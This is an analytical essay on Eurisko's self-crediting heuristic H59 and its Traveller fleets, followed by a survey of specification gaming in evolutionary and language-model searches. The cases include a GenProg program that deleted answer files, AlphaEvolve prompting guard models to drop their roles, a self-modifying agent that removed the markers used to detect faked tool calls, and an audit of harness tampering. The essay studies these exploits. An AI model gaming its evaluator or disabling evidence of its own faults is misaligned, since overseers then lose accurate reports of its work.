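| 16 minutes | 1,875 | 4,875 |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 | 2,600 |

Eurisko could easily have run ten thousand battles in 1,300 hours, but to run them in 500 hours it would have had to average 3 minutes or less per battle, and it also needed time to analyse the results and design new fleets. Johnson presumably got the figure of ten thousand from Lenat. It is more believable as a total for both years than for the few weeks before the first tournament, though it could still be right for 1981 if Eurisko's heuristics for predicting a winner cut most battles short.

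The figure of 500 hours is plausible, since a month of overnight runs on one machine would come to 360 hours and Lenat used more than one machine on some nights.

Lenat could not have directed Eurisko's battles one by one, but he had many chances to redirect the search. He reviewed it once for every 12 hours of machine time, or about 108 times in 1,300 hours. If Eurisko ran 10,000 battles in that time, it ran about 92 between reviews.

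### What other players found without Eurisko

The runner-up at Origins in 1981 had a fleet much like Lenat's, apart from the lifeboats and the ships for destroying them. That player had no help from Eurisko and designed the fleet before seeing Lenat's.

Housman's remark that "rocks" won tournaments that year is consistent with this, though he may have been thinking of Lenat's own win. His complaints about players in general are more informative. Besides the single batteries and the constant use of emergency agility, he complains that many players tried to get around the limit on pilots by using robots, a trick Lenat does not mention.

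However, Housman was writing at the end of 1981, several months after Origins. Lenat cites Wiseman's report on the tournament in the *Journal of the Travellers Aid Society*, the game's own magazine, which printed the complete design of the winning fleet that year. Some of the players Housman describes may have copied the single batteries from it, though the runner-up could not have.

People could evidently find the general direction of the winning design, and at least some of the loopholes, without a discovery program. This weakens the case that Eurisko was unusually good at finding them. It also makes Lenat's account more believable, because he does not claim that Eurisko found something no player could have. Eurisko contributed by taking the design further than the runner-up had and adding the special ships, and it did this for someone who had never played the game.

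A simpler program might have done as well. The opening post of *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online discussion, suggests that the win is better evidence about TCS than about Eurisko, because any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. One participant compares TCS with the board game Risk. Once people could play Risk on computers in the 1980s, they played many more games and soon noticed how much it helped to hold Australia early. Another participant thinks that even 40 per cent gives Eurisko too much credit, since Lenat was promoting his software.

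The opening post proposes writing an ordinary genetic program for TCS to see whether it arrives at a similar fleet. Nobody in the discussion reports having done it. A fair test would use the same battle simulator, starting fleet and computing time that Lenat used, but replace Eurisko's design rules with random changes. If the random version reached a similar fleet, the rules would deserve little of the credit.

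Lenat made a comparison of this kind in another project, in which Eurisko simulated animals that competed and reproduced. He reports that the animals hardly improved when their mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the changes. For example, one animal gained thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat gives no figures. The result also may not carry over to TCS, where the runner-up's fleet suggests that good designs were easier to find.

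### What the critics said about AM and Eurisko

By the time Johnson's article appeared, researchers were debating what Lenat's programs had achieved. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) object to the common practice in artificial intelligence of building large, impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory they contain. They argue that this gives other researchers no stable base to build on. Their example is AM, whose techniques they found obscure despite its impressive performance.

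Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that most of the specific complaints came from miscommunication, but that the most serious ones concerned heuristics missing from the published account. Lenat's thesis described AM in informal pseudocode, and *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a blog post about the papers, attributes several of his critics' misunderstandings to that choice.

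Ritchie and Hanna's complaint applies even more strongly to Eurisko. In his thesis, Lenat told readers where to find AM on a Stanford computer and which four files to take if they wanted to "steal" it. He never released Eurisko, and white-flame thinks Lenat carefully avoided the technical details in his papers. For about 40 years, outsiders could check Lenat's descriptions of Eurisko only against his other descriptions of it.

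Other criticisms apply mainly to AM. Lenat concedes that AM's success looks like a fluke, because useful mathematical concepts happen to be short expressions in Lisp. He also attaches little significance to its discovery of arithmetic. AM started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic, so whoever gave AM that concept had already done part of the discovering.

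Eurisko's designs for TCS also depended on a representation people had supplied, but most of it came from the rulebook. The game's designers had already divided ships into armour, engines, weapons and so on. Lenat did not have to choose these categories with a particular winning fleet in mind, and every other player used the same ones.

Haase found a more specific weakness in how AM arrived at numbers. The heuristic CANONIZE looked for a way to make any two lists of the same length equal, and did so by replacing every element with the symbol T. A list of three colours and a list of three animals both became a list of three Ts, which could stand for the number 3.

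Lenat then named the collection of such lists "Numbers". Haase points out that the name supplied a connection that AM had not made, since AM had only a special kind of list and no concept of the class of all three-element lists. AM also could not use CANONIZE again, because the heuristic recognised only a few built-in ways of grouping lists, and the lists it produced had no structure left to group. This flaw was in AM, and Haase does not attribute it to Eurisko.

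The risk of reading too much into a program's output applied to Eurisko, but less to its fleets, because a fleet wins or loses a battle however people describe it. The risk is greater with H59, because nobody outside Lenat's group is known to have seen its code. The phrase "put its own name down as one of the discoverers" is Lenat's interpretation of what that code did.

In 1987 Schmidhuber criticised Eurisko itself for depending on its user's judgement. As the survey by Ren and colleagues presents this criticism, Eurisko had no credit assignment that could work fully without a user. Schmidhuber co-wrote the survey, so it restates his view and is not a second opinion.

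The criticism fits Eurisko's work in mathematics well. In about 500 hours Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, but people then inspected those 200 to confirm the ratings. The criticism fits the fleets less well, because the simulated battles showed which fleet was better without anyone's help. Lenat applied his judgement afterwards, when he reviewed the rules Eurisko had drawn from the results.

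H59 is good evidence for Schmidhuber's point, because people had to find the mistake that Eurisko's own credit assignment had made.

Lenat also called his explanation of Eurisko's successes circular. He argued that discovery programs do best in fields that are little explored, easy to simulate and too large to search exhaustively, and that TCS and three-dimensional chips came closest to meeting these conditions. But he had derived the conditions from those same projects, and he said that only further work could test the argument.

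### The code turns up

Lenat later said that he had not kept a copy of either program. The search that found them began on 24 November 2023, a few months after his death, when white-flame and another enthusiast, aindilis, were discussing how freely Lenat had offered AM to readers of his thesis and how protective he later became of his software. "AM" is useless as a search term, so white-flame searched for the names of the program's files given in the thesis, including TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6.

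The search led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory that Bruce Baumgart created. Lenat's files were there under his initials, DBL, and no longer had password protection. AM had its own area, but the files for Eurisko and Traveller were harder to tell apart. White-flame had roughly sorted them by topic by 2 January 2024.

Another enthusiast, seveno4, then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of Xerox's Lisp system. According to the published instructions, a user only has to compile and load a file called EUR and type a command to start the program. Eurisko was therefore a real program, and people can now compare its code with Lenat's papers.

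The instructions do not mention H59 or the Traveller fleets, and nobody is known to have reproduced either. The surviving files include Housman's draft rule changes and the run logs of March 1981, which show Eurisko writing heuristics and recording credit. white-flame's account does not establish whether the Traveller files contain a working battle simulator.

Much of the most useful material was probably never stored at Stanford. Lenat ran the fleet battles on the Xerox 1100, a personal Lisp machine, and thanks both Xerox PARC and Stanford for the use of their computers. The heading of his log of 20 March 1981 dates the program to February, four months before he made the unit for energy guns. The later versions of Eurisko, which included the 146 units as modified by the battles and the design rules with their MyCreator slots, may have existed only on Xerox machines, in which case they are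 probably lost. But Lenat was still storing some Traveller material at Stanford in February 1982, when he saved Housman's draft there, so more may turn up.

Running the surviving code would not reproduce the original runs. The March log repeatedly shows Eurisko choosing a slot at random, so two runs from the same starting point would soon diverge. If a new run produced a heuristic that put its own name on other heuristics' discoveries, it would show that Eurisko could write such a rule. Failure to produce one would be only weak evidence that it couldn't, because H59 may have needed an unlikely series of edits or more heuristics than the dozen or so in the log.

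### The puzzle of H59's name

H59 has the kind of name that Lenat gave to heuristics he wrote himself. In the 20 March log, Eurisko's starting heuristics have names like H1 and H12. When Eurisko copied a unit, it added a hyphen and a number to the original name, as in H1-1, Abbrev-2 and Worth-1. It named its conjectures the same way, starting with Conjec-1. The three heuristics that Lenat wrote for managing Traveller simulations are H61, H62 and H63.

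This raises the possibility that a person typed in H59, which would make the episode a programming mistake rather than a case of a search finding a way to cheat. But Lenat says plainly that Eurisko wrote H59, and his group's initial puzzlement over the rule would be odd if one of them had written it.

There are several innocent explanations. Lenat may have given H59 a plain number when he decided to keep it, or a different version of Eurisko may have named heuristics differently. He may also have changed the name for publication. In the same paper he calls a mutant of H12 "H12'", but Eurisko named copies differently in the log.

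H59's number may support Lenat's statement that it was one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote. Lenat gave Eurisko 50 heuristics for its work in mathematics, which he, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed from AM's 243. If the heuristics that people entered took the numbering to somewhere in the fifties, and Eurisko continued the series, H59 would have been among its first. H61 to H63 would have followed when Lenat added Traveller.

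This is only a guess, and it does not explain why Eurisko was using hyphenated names in March 1981. The name alone cannot show who wrote H59. A surviving copy of H59's unit would be much better evidence, because its MyCreator slot should record whether a person or a heuristic made it. But by Johnson's account, H59 wrote its own name in such slots, so an investigator would also want to see the code and the log of the task that created H59.

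### How well supported is each claim?

Most later accounts of Eurisko depend at least partly on Lenat. Johnson interviewed him, and other writers may have relied on his papers or on Johnson, so accounts that agree may all be repeating what Lenat said. The table is therefore based on the best evidence for each claim, not the number of accounts.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Details |
|---|---|---|
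| Eurisko was a working program | reproduction | seveno4 ran the recovered code |
| Eurisko wrote new heuristics by editing old ones | surviving file | the logs of March 1981 |
| Edits could send credit to the wrong heuristic | surviving file | in the 20 March log, the code of the copy H1-2 credits H1 |
| H59 gained Worth by signing other heuristics' finds | Lenat's testimony | his 1983 paper and Johnson's interview |
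| Protected code stopped this | Lenat's testimony | he does not say what the code contained |
| Lenat's fleet won at Origins in 1981 | outside record | the report in the game's magazine |
| The 1981 fleet used gaps in the rules | outside record | the fleet listing and the rules, for the drop tanks and single batteries |
| Eurisko designed ships with two spare crew | Lenat's testimony | no ship in the 1981 listing matches |
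| Lenat won again in 1982 | Lenat's testimony | players repeat it, but nobody has found a listing of the fleet |
| Eurisko, not Lenat, found the loopholes | Lenat's testimony | no log of the Traveller runs has turned up |
| General heuristics from 1981 helped in 1982 | Lenat's testimony | he reports no run without them |
| Damaged ships sank themselves in 1982 | Lenat's testimony | his other 1983 paper and Gladwell's article |

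The story of the self-sinking ships appears in one account from the 1980s, long before Gladwell's 2009 article. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat lists among the loopholes opened by the new rules a ship that fired on itself and sank when damaged, so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. He was telling the story within about a year of the tournament, so it is considerably more credible than a 27-year-old memory. It is still his word alone, and he does not say there whether any ship did this in a tournament battle.

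The two most important claims, that Eurisko wrote H59 and that it found the loopholes, both depend on Lenat's word, but the second is more doubtful. The H59 story is unflattering to Lenat, since he and his colleagues mistook a worthless rule for their best one. The March logs also confirm that heuristics wrote their own names into the credit records and that Eurisko could edit the code that did so. The loophole claim, however, made his program look good. The best check would have come from someone who watched both the overnight runs and the morning reviews, and Lenat mentions nobody but himself who did.

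## Have other searching programs exploited their own scoring?

For years, researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection shared stories like Lenat's mostly with each other. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for such stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

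In most of these searches, a program kept a population of candidates and copied them with random changes, making the most copies of those with the highest scores. Because the changes were random, only the score contained information about what the researcher wanted.

### Brakes, jumpers and organisms that stopped copying

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A candidate program scored well if it put little strain on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect candidates appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

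The scores were suspiciously good because of a fault in the physics simulator. Some candidates produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, just as a counter that goes up to 65,535 stores 65,536 as 0. The simulator then recorded no strain. Eurisko's trick with two spare crew members also relied on how a rule stored a number.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which occasionally produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of whichever block had been lowest at the start. As in the Traveller tournaments, the new rule closed one loophole and opened another. Some creatures evolved a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air and improved their scores almost tenfold.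 The scores looked like a success, and Krcah saw the problem only when he watched the creatures move.

Charles Ofria, by contrast, wanted to stop a score from rising. He was studying how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) cope with frequent mutations, and he did not want them to evolve faster copying. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose.

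Ofria discovered that his test always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly afterwards. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms then randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying.

A simple model shows why that worked. If an organism performs such a task with probability p, it passes the test with probability 1 − p and then benefits on a fraction p of later occasions. Its expected gain is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues describe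 the organisms as "playing dead", but this required no planning, since organisms that happened to slow down during the test survived it.

Another program used an exploit to beat other people's entries, as Eurisko did with its fleets. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One entry, a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

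These stories do not show how often such exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The stories also cover only exploits that somebody noticed, often because a result was too good to believe. A loophole that raised scores by only a few per cent might easily have passed for progress.

### GenProg and the missing answer files

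GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them. A person writes a set of tests, and variants that pass more tests leave more offspring. Lehman and colleagues report three exploits from different projects.

In the first project, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. Checking that the output still contained all the original numbers would have caught this.

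In another experiment, researchers limited each candidate program's processor time so that none could tie up the computer. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Both this exploit and the empty list are examples of specification gaming.

In the remaining exploit, a candidate program tampered with the evaluator. Researchers had stored the correct outputs in text files and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched them. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file to compare.

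This is the closest match to H59 in a search with no language model. In both cases, a candidate changed a record that the evaluator relied on. But H59 raised only its own score, while the missing files gave every candidate a perfect score. The program that deleted the files gained no advantage over the other candidates, and the scores no longer distinguished good repairs from bad ones.

The researchers stopped all three exploits by changing the score or banning certain behaviour, and GenProg then produced genuine repairs. Lehman and colleagues say it often succeeds, but they do not say how many runs went wrong.

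### A language model proposes and a fixed program scores

Some newer searches use a language model instead of random mutation to propose candidates. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, including a great deal about what people usually mean when they set a task. These searches therefore allow a different comparison with Eurisko, though they are not evidence about programs without statistical training.

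AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model rewrite some of its better programs, then scores the new versions with a fixed piece of code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. They don't say how often this happened in their general description of it.

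AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring on the first problem the researchers tried, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. The researchers report that it always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

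Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve by sampling its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. It would greatly overestimate the area under a curve with a very thin spike at each of those points and nothing in between. On related problems, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width, and AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

The researchers caught another exploit because mathematicians had already proved the right answer. The problem asks how few triangles a large network of points can have when a given share of the pairs of points are linked. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each as a dot, with the share of linked pairs on the horizontal axis and the share of triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined the dots with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a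 smaller area than the proven minimum.

The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between them passes below it:

| Share of pairs linked | Proven minimum share of triangles | Straight line between the end points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 58.3% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| 66.7% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

AlphaEvolve supplied networks at the ends of a bulge and none in the middle, which earned it credit for networks that cannot exist. Georgiev and colleagues changed the evaluator to fill each gap with a cautious upper limit. In this example, the limit at 58.3 per cent would be 22.2 per cent, and a candidate could lower it only by supplying more real networks. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

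To make the task harder, the researchers had not told the language model what the problem was and had asked only for 100 lists of numbers. The model therefore had little chance of detecting that the improvement was false, whatever it had learned about mathematics.

AlphaEvolve had much more information in an experiment with a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind one particular door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes-or-no questions and then chose a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

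AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the complicated questions confused the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules. Later programs told the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and the last of them averaged the full $110.

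This exploit is less clear-cut than the others, because the honest strategy was already correct and lost money only when the guards made mistakes. But AlphaEvolve's own text had distinguished following the rules from getting around them, and the search still later rewarded the programs that got around them.

Something similar happened when Georgiev and colleagues let evolved programs question a cheap language model about a hidden mathematical function. The best programs ended up being those that tricked the model into revealing the function fastest. The researchers then restricted the model's answers to yes or no.

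Researchers who use AlphaEvolve therefore have to design the score as carefully as the problem. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) assigns this work to the mathematician, along with interpreting the results and proving any general theorem.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve's programs were separate from the code that scored them, whereas H59 was part of the system that kept its score. Agents that rewrite themselves are a closer modern comparison. An agent here is a language model and the code that lets it use tools and carry out tasks.

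*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version. The agents can change their own code but not the procedure that picks and tests them.

In one experiment, the researchers used this system to try to fix a fault in the language model behind the agents. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result without using the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

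To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a call. The evaluator checked that text for markers and gave each agent a score of up to 2, averaged over three tasks.

In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. The researchers describe this one case and give no overall rate.

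H59 added false entries to a record, while this agent stopped a record from being made. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, but the agents still contained the code that produced the evidence those functions used. Protecting only the calculation of Worth would have left Eurisko with the same weakness.

The researchers report, without giving figures, that such exploits were less frequent when the scoring functions were hidden from the agents. Access to those functions would not help random mutation, but a language model can read code and use it to choose its next change. Eurisko's heuristics could also read the program's code, though nobody knows whether that helped produce H59.

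In a later design, described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt for each self-modification forbids changes to the tests and evaluation code. The agent that removed the markers had also received an instruction, so a prompt alone is a weak safeguard.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) instead lets the search improve its own evaluators. A new evaluator has to pass a check against known answers, and the evaluators cannot influence that check. Miller and Drexler's proposed market for Eurisko had a similar division.

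### An audit of published runs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) comes closest to measuring how common the problem is. The harness is the code that runs a language model, scores it and keeps its records. Wang, Zhang and Shao had another language model examine the changes made in published runs of five systems. Four of these improve agents or their workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, is a research system whose agents modify their own workspaces.

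| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues count a change as tampering if it breaks any of seven requirements, such as keeping accurate records or including every required test, regardless of its purpose or whether it raised the score. These percentages can therefore include careless edits to a log, so they are not rates of cheating.

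The auditing model also made mistakes. In trials with planted edits, it missed about 25 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. A round can contain many edits. If it had ten harmless ones, each with a 6.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag at least one of them 48 per cent of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because Wang and colleagues matched each harmless planted edit to a tampering one. But a system that makes larger changes would still cause more false alarms, so even the ranking in the table is uncertain.

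Their evidence on inheritance makes it harder to dismiss the findings as carelessness that selection would soon remove. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agent, 80 to 100 rounds later. Selection by score had not removed them, just as nothing in Eurisko's scoring removed H59.

### Searches that turned out to be honest

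A result that looks impossibly good is sometimes genuine. Babak Hodjat tested EC-star, a system for running evolutionary searches on many computers, on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on. EC-star produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work, and the researchers suspected an exploit.

The researchers ran a solution on every possible case, which is practical for small multiplexers (one with 11 inputs has only 2,048 cases), and the solution got all of them right. It used fewer rules by relying on the order in which the system evaluated them. Nobody had planned for that, but the solution did what the researchers wanted.

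AlphaEvolve also failed on several problems without exploiting the score. In one, Georgiev and colleagues used it to search for a convex polygon in which every corner has at least four other corners at the same distance from it. They expected the search to produce false solutions with corners very close together, so they penalised short sides in the score. AlphaEvolve did not find a polygon that met the condition.

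They took a similar precaution when they asked for cylinders of equal width that all touch each other. AlphaEvolve could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders that meet extremely far away, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a fixed cube. AlphaEvolve found a solution for seven cylinders with an error of around 10^-23, but for eight it could not get the error below 0.003. If an easy loophole had remained, the search for eight cylinders would probably have found it.

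The main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine also produced real improvements. The researchers tested whether agents had merely adapted to the quirks of one set of programming tasks by trying them on another set that had played no part in their selection:

| Tasks used for selection | Tasks used for the check | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
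| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

An exploit that worked only on the first set would not have produced these gains. The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. These results do not contradict the audit, because an agent can become better at programming while its record-keeping gets worse. Some of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their ancestry.

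*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that successive agents became less likely to raise their scores without doing the intended job. This is more surprising because the system selected agents by a numerical grade, which might have been expected to favour those that inflate their grades. The researchers measured the rate on a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics chips.

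The test used 38 combinations of task and context, so each one accounts for 2.6 percentage points and small differences mean little. The researchers also could not identify which changes to the agents caused the fall. Still, the fall is a counterexample to the idea that selection by score must make such behaviour more common.

### How the cases compare with Eurisko

The exploits differ in what a candidate could change, how much the proposer could have known about what the designers intended, and what people did during the search.

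| Exploit | Could a candidate change what the evaluator used? | Information about the intention | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, H59 | yes, the lists of discoverers | none beyond the heuristics and scores | Lenat's group monitored the rule |
| Eurisko, Traveller fleets | no, a fleet could not change the rules | the written rules and Lenat's heuristics | Lenat reviewed the design rules about every 12 hours |
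| Feldt's aircraft brake | no | only the score | none reported during the search |
| Ofria's organisms | no | none | Ofria revised the test |
| GenProg, deleted files | yes, the correct answers | only the score | inspection after the scores jumped |
| AlphaEvolve, triangles | no | withheld from the model | researchers revised the evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve, guards | yes, by influencing the models that played the guards | the rules of the puzzle | none reported during the search |
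| Darwin Gödel Machine, markers | yes, the evidence in the log | an explicit instruction | none during the search |

Blocking candidates' access to the scoring records would have stopped H59 and protected GenProg's answer files. It would not have helped with the aircraft brake or the triangle problem, where the candidates only submitted answers and the evaluator scored them wrongly. Eurisko's fleets are like these last two cases, since no one has suggested that they interfered with the simulator.

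Eurisko's lack of common sense, which Lenat considered an advantage, could help to explain the fleets, since a search without preconceptions can try 96 small ships as readily as 20 large ones. But common sense about a task does not reliably prevent exploits. The model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents was explicitly told to leave the markers alone, and AlphaEvolve was given the rules of the guard puzzle. In both searches, candidates that ignored these instructions or rules still scored higher.

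Lenat's regular reviews gave Eurisko more human help during its search than most of the other programs had. No one approved individual changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator ranked its candidates automatically. These searches show that a program can find exploits without a person picking out the promising ones. This makes Lenat's account of the fleets more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the work was his.

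People mattered more in recognising the exploits afterwards. Krcah had to watch his creatures move, the GenProg researchers had to inspect the broken programs, and Georgiev and colleagues needed a proven minimum to compare with AlphaEvolve's score. Ren and colleagues argue that self-improving agents still need better ways to evaluate and verify their own changes. Eurisko had the same weakness, which made it depend on its user.

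## Is finding loopholes a general property of search?

Eurisko had no neural network and learned from no body of training data, so neither can explain H59 or the fleets. A more general explanation needs only three premises:

1. The score and the intention behind it differ somewhere, so some candidate scores well without being what the person wanted.
2. The search can reach such a candidate.
3. The search keeps candidates according to their scores.

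None of these depends on how the search produces its candidates. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, similarly argues that AI systems face the same pressures whether people build them from neural nets, theorem provers, genetic algorithms or production systems, which are collections of if-then rules much like Eurisko's heuristics.

Omohundro was talking about systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *the fantasies around basic ai drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that no existing AI is like that. It argues that people write the algorithm and define the space it searches, so the goals are theirs, whether or not the algorithm uses symbolic rules. This is a fair objection to claims about what programs want, but it doesn't affect the three premises, which also attribute the intention to a person and require the program only to keep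 what scores well.

The premises support a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that any kind of search can find a loophole. One genuine case is enough to show this for symbolic programs, and H59 is such a case if Lenat described it correctly. The strong claim is that searches usually will find loopholes. Whether this is true depends on how common the loopholes are, how long the search runs and what else it finds.

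Each premise can also fail. A proof checker's score differs little from what people intend, provided that somebody has stated the right theorem. Cao and Yang note that AI discovery has advanced fastest in fields with formal checks like this that are easy to run. Hayek's agents could not access their own bank balances, because their language had no instruction for it. A person who reads the results before keeping any is not selecting by score alone.

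### How likely is a search to find a loophole?

Suppose a fraction p of all candidates are loopholes that score higher than any honest solution. One random try misses them with probability 1 − p. N independent tries all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of finding at least one loophole is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Winning loopholes | Tries | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,000 | 86% |
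| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 95% |

Two of these numbers relate to Eurisko. Lenat estimated that about 1 in 500 plausible chip designs was interesting, and Johnson put the number of simulated fleet battles at 10,000. But Lenat's estimate is for useful devices, and nobody has estimated how common loopholes were in any of Eurisko's domains.

Lenat used his figure to describe which problems suit a discovery program. If useful devices were one in a billion, no computer of the 1980s would find them, and if they were one in five, nobody would need a program. Similarly, loopholes cause trouble when they are too rare for the author of a score to notice but common enough for a search to find. The author will probably notice a loophole that one candidate in five uses, and a short search will almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a billion.

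As long as p is above zero, the chance of finding a loophole approaches certainty as the number of tries grows. A better search method has a similar effect. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 blog post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. They conclude that stating the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve.

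Eurisko used the results of earlier battles to choose new designs, so its tries were not independent. This can make a loophole much easier to find. Suppose a loophole needs four particular settings, each with ten options. A random design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting all four right, so 40 random designs have a 0.4 per cent chance of including one that does. But if each correct setting raises the score by itself, a program can test the settings one at a time and needs at most 40 tests.

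Guidance can also steer a search away from a loophole. The crew trick, for example, required two spare people, and one alone gave no benefit, so a program that added one person at a time and kept only improvements would have stopped at 99.

Lenat does not explain how Eurisko got past that point, but in another project it learned to make two changes together. When its simulated animals improved after a change in one trait, Eurisko looked for a second trait that had also changed. It then made the second change more likely whenever it made the first. One such pair was a weaker defence in combat and a sharper sense of nearby predators. The weaker defence would presumably have been harmful by itself.

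Whether a search ends with a loophole or an honest solution also depends on how long it runs. Suppose that 1 candidate in 500 is a good honest solution, and 1 in 50,000 is a loophole that scores even higher. A search that stops at the first good score has about a 1 per cent chance of ending with a loophole. If it keeps the best result from 1,000 tries, the chance is 2 per cent, and with 100,000 tries it is 86 per cent. The scoring and the mix of candidates are the same in each case, so the longest search usually ends with a loophole only because it tries more candidates.

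*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments by other researchers. As a program improved its score, its real performance rose at first, then suddenly collapsed while the score kept rising. A score that has worked well so far may therefore fail under a longer search.

### When is a score safe?

Skalse and colleagues also asked when a score can never mislead a search. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the program optimises.

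They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π collects, the rewards are hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that

- J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′), and
- J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A pair of rewards, one for the score and one for the real outcome, is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the score and make the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

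The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It receives a separate reward for each room, and for now it either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | the proxy never reverses a true preference |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
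| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | any two rooms are worth more than any one |
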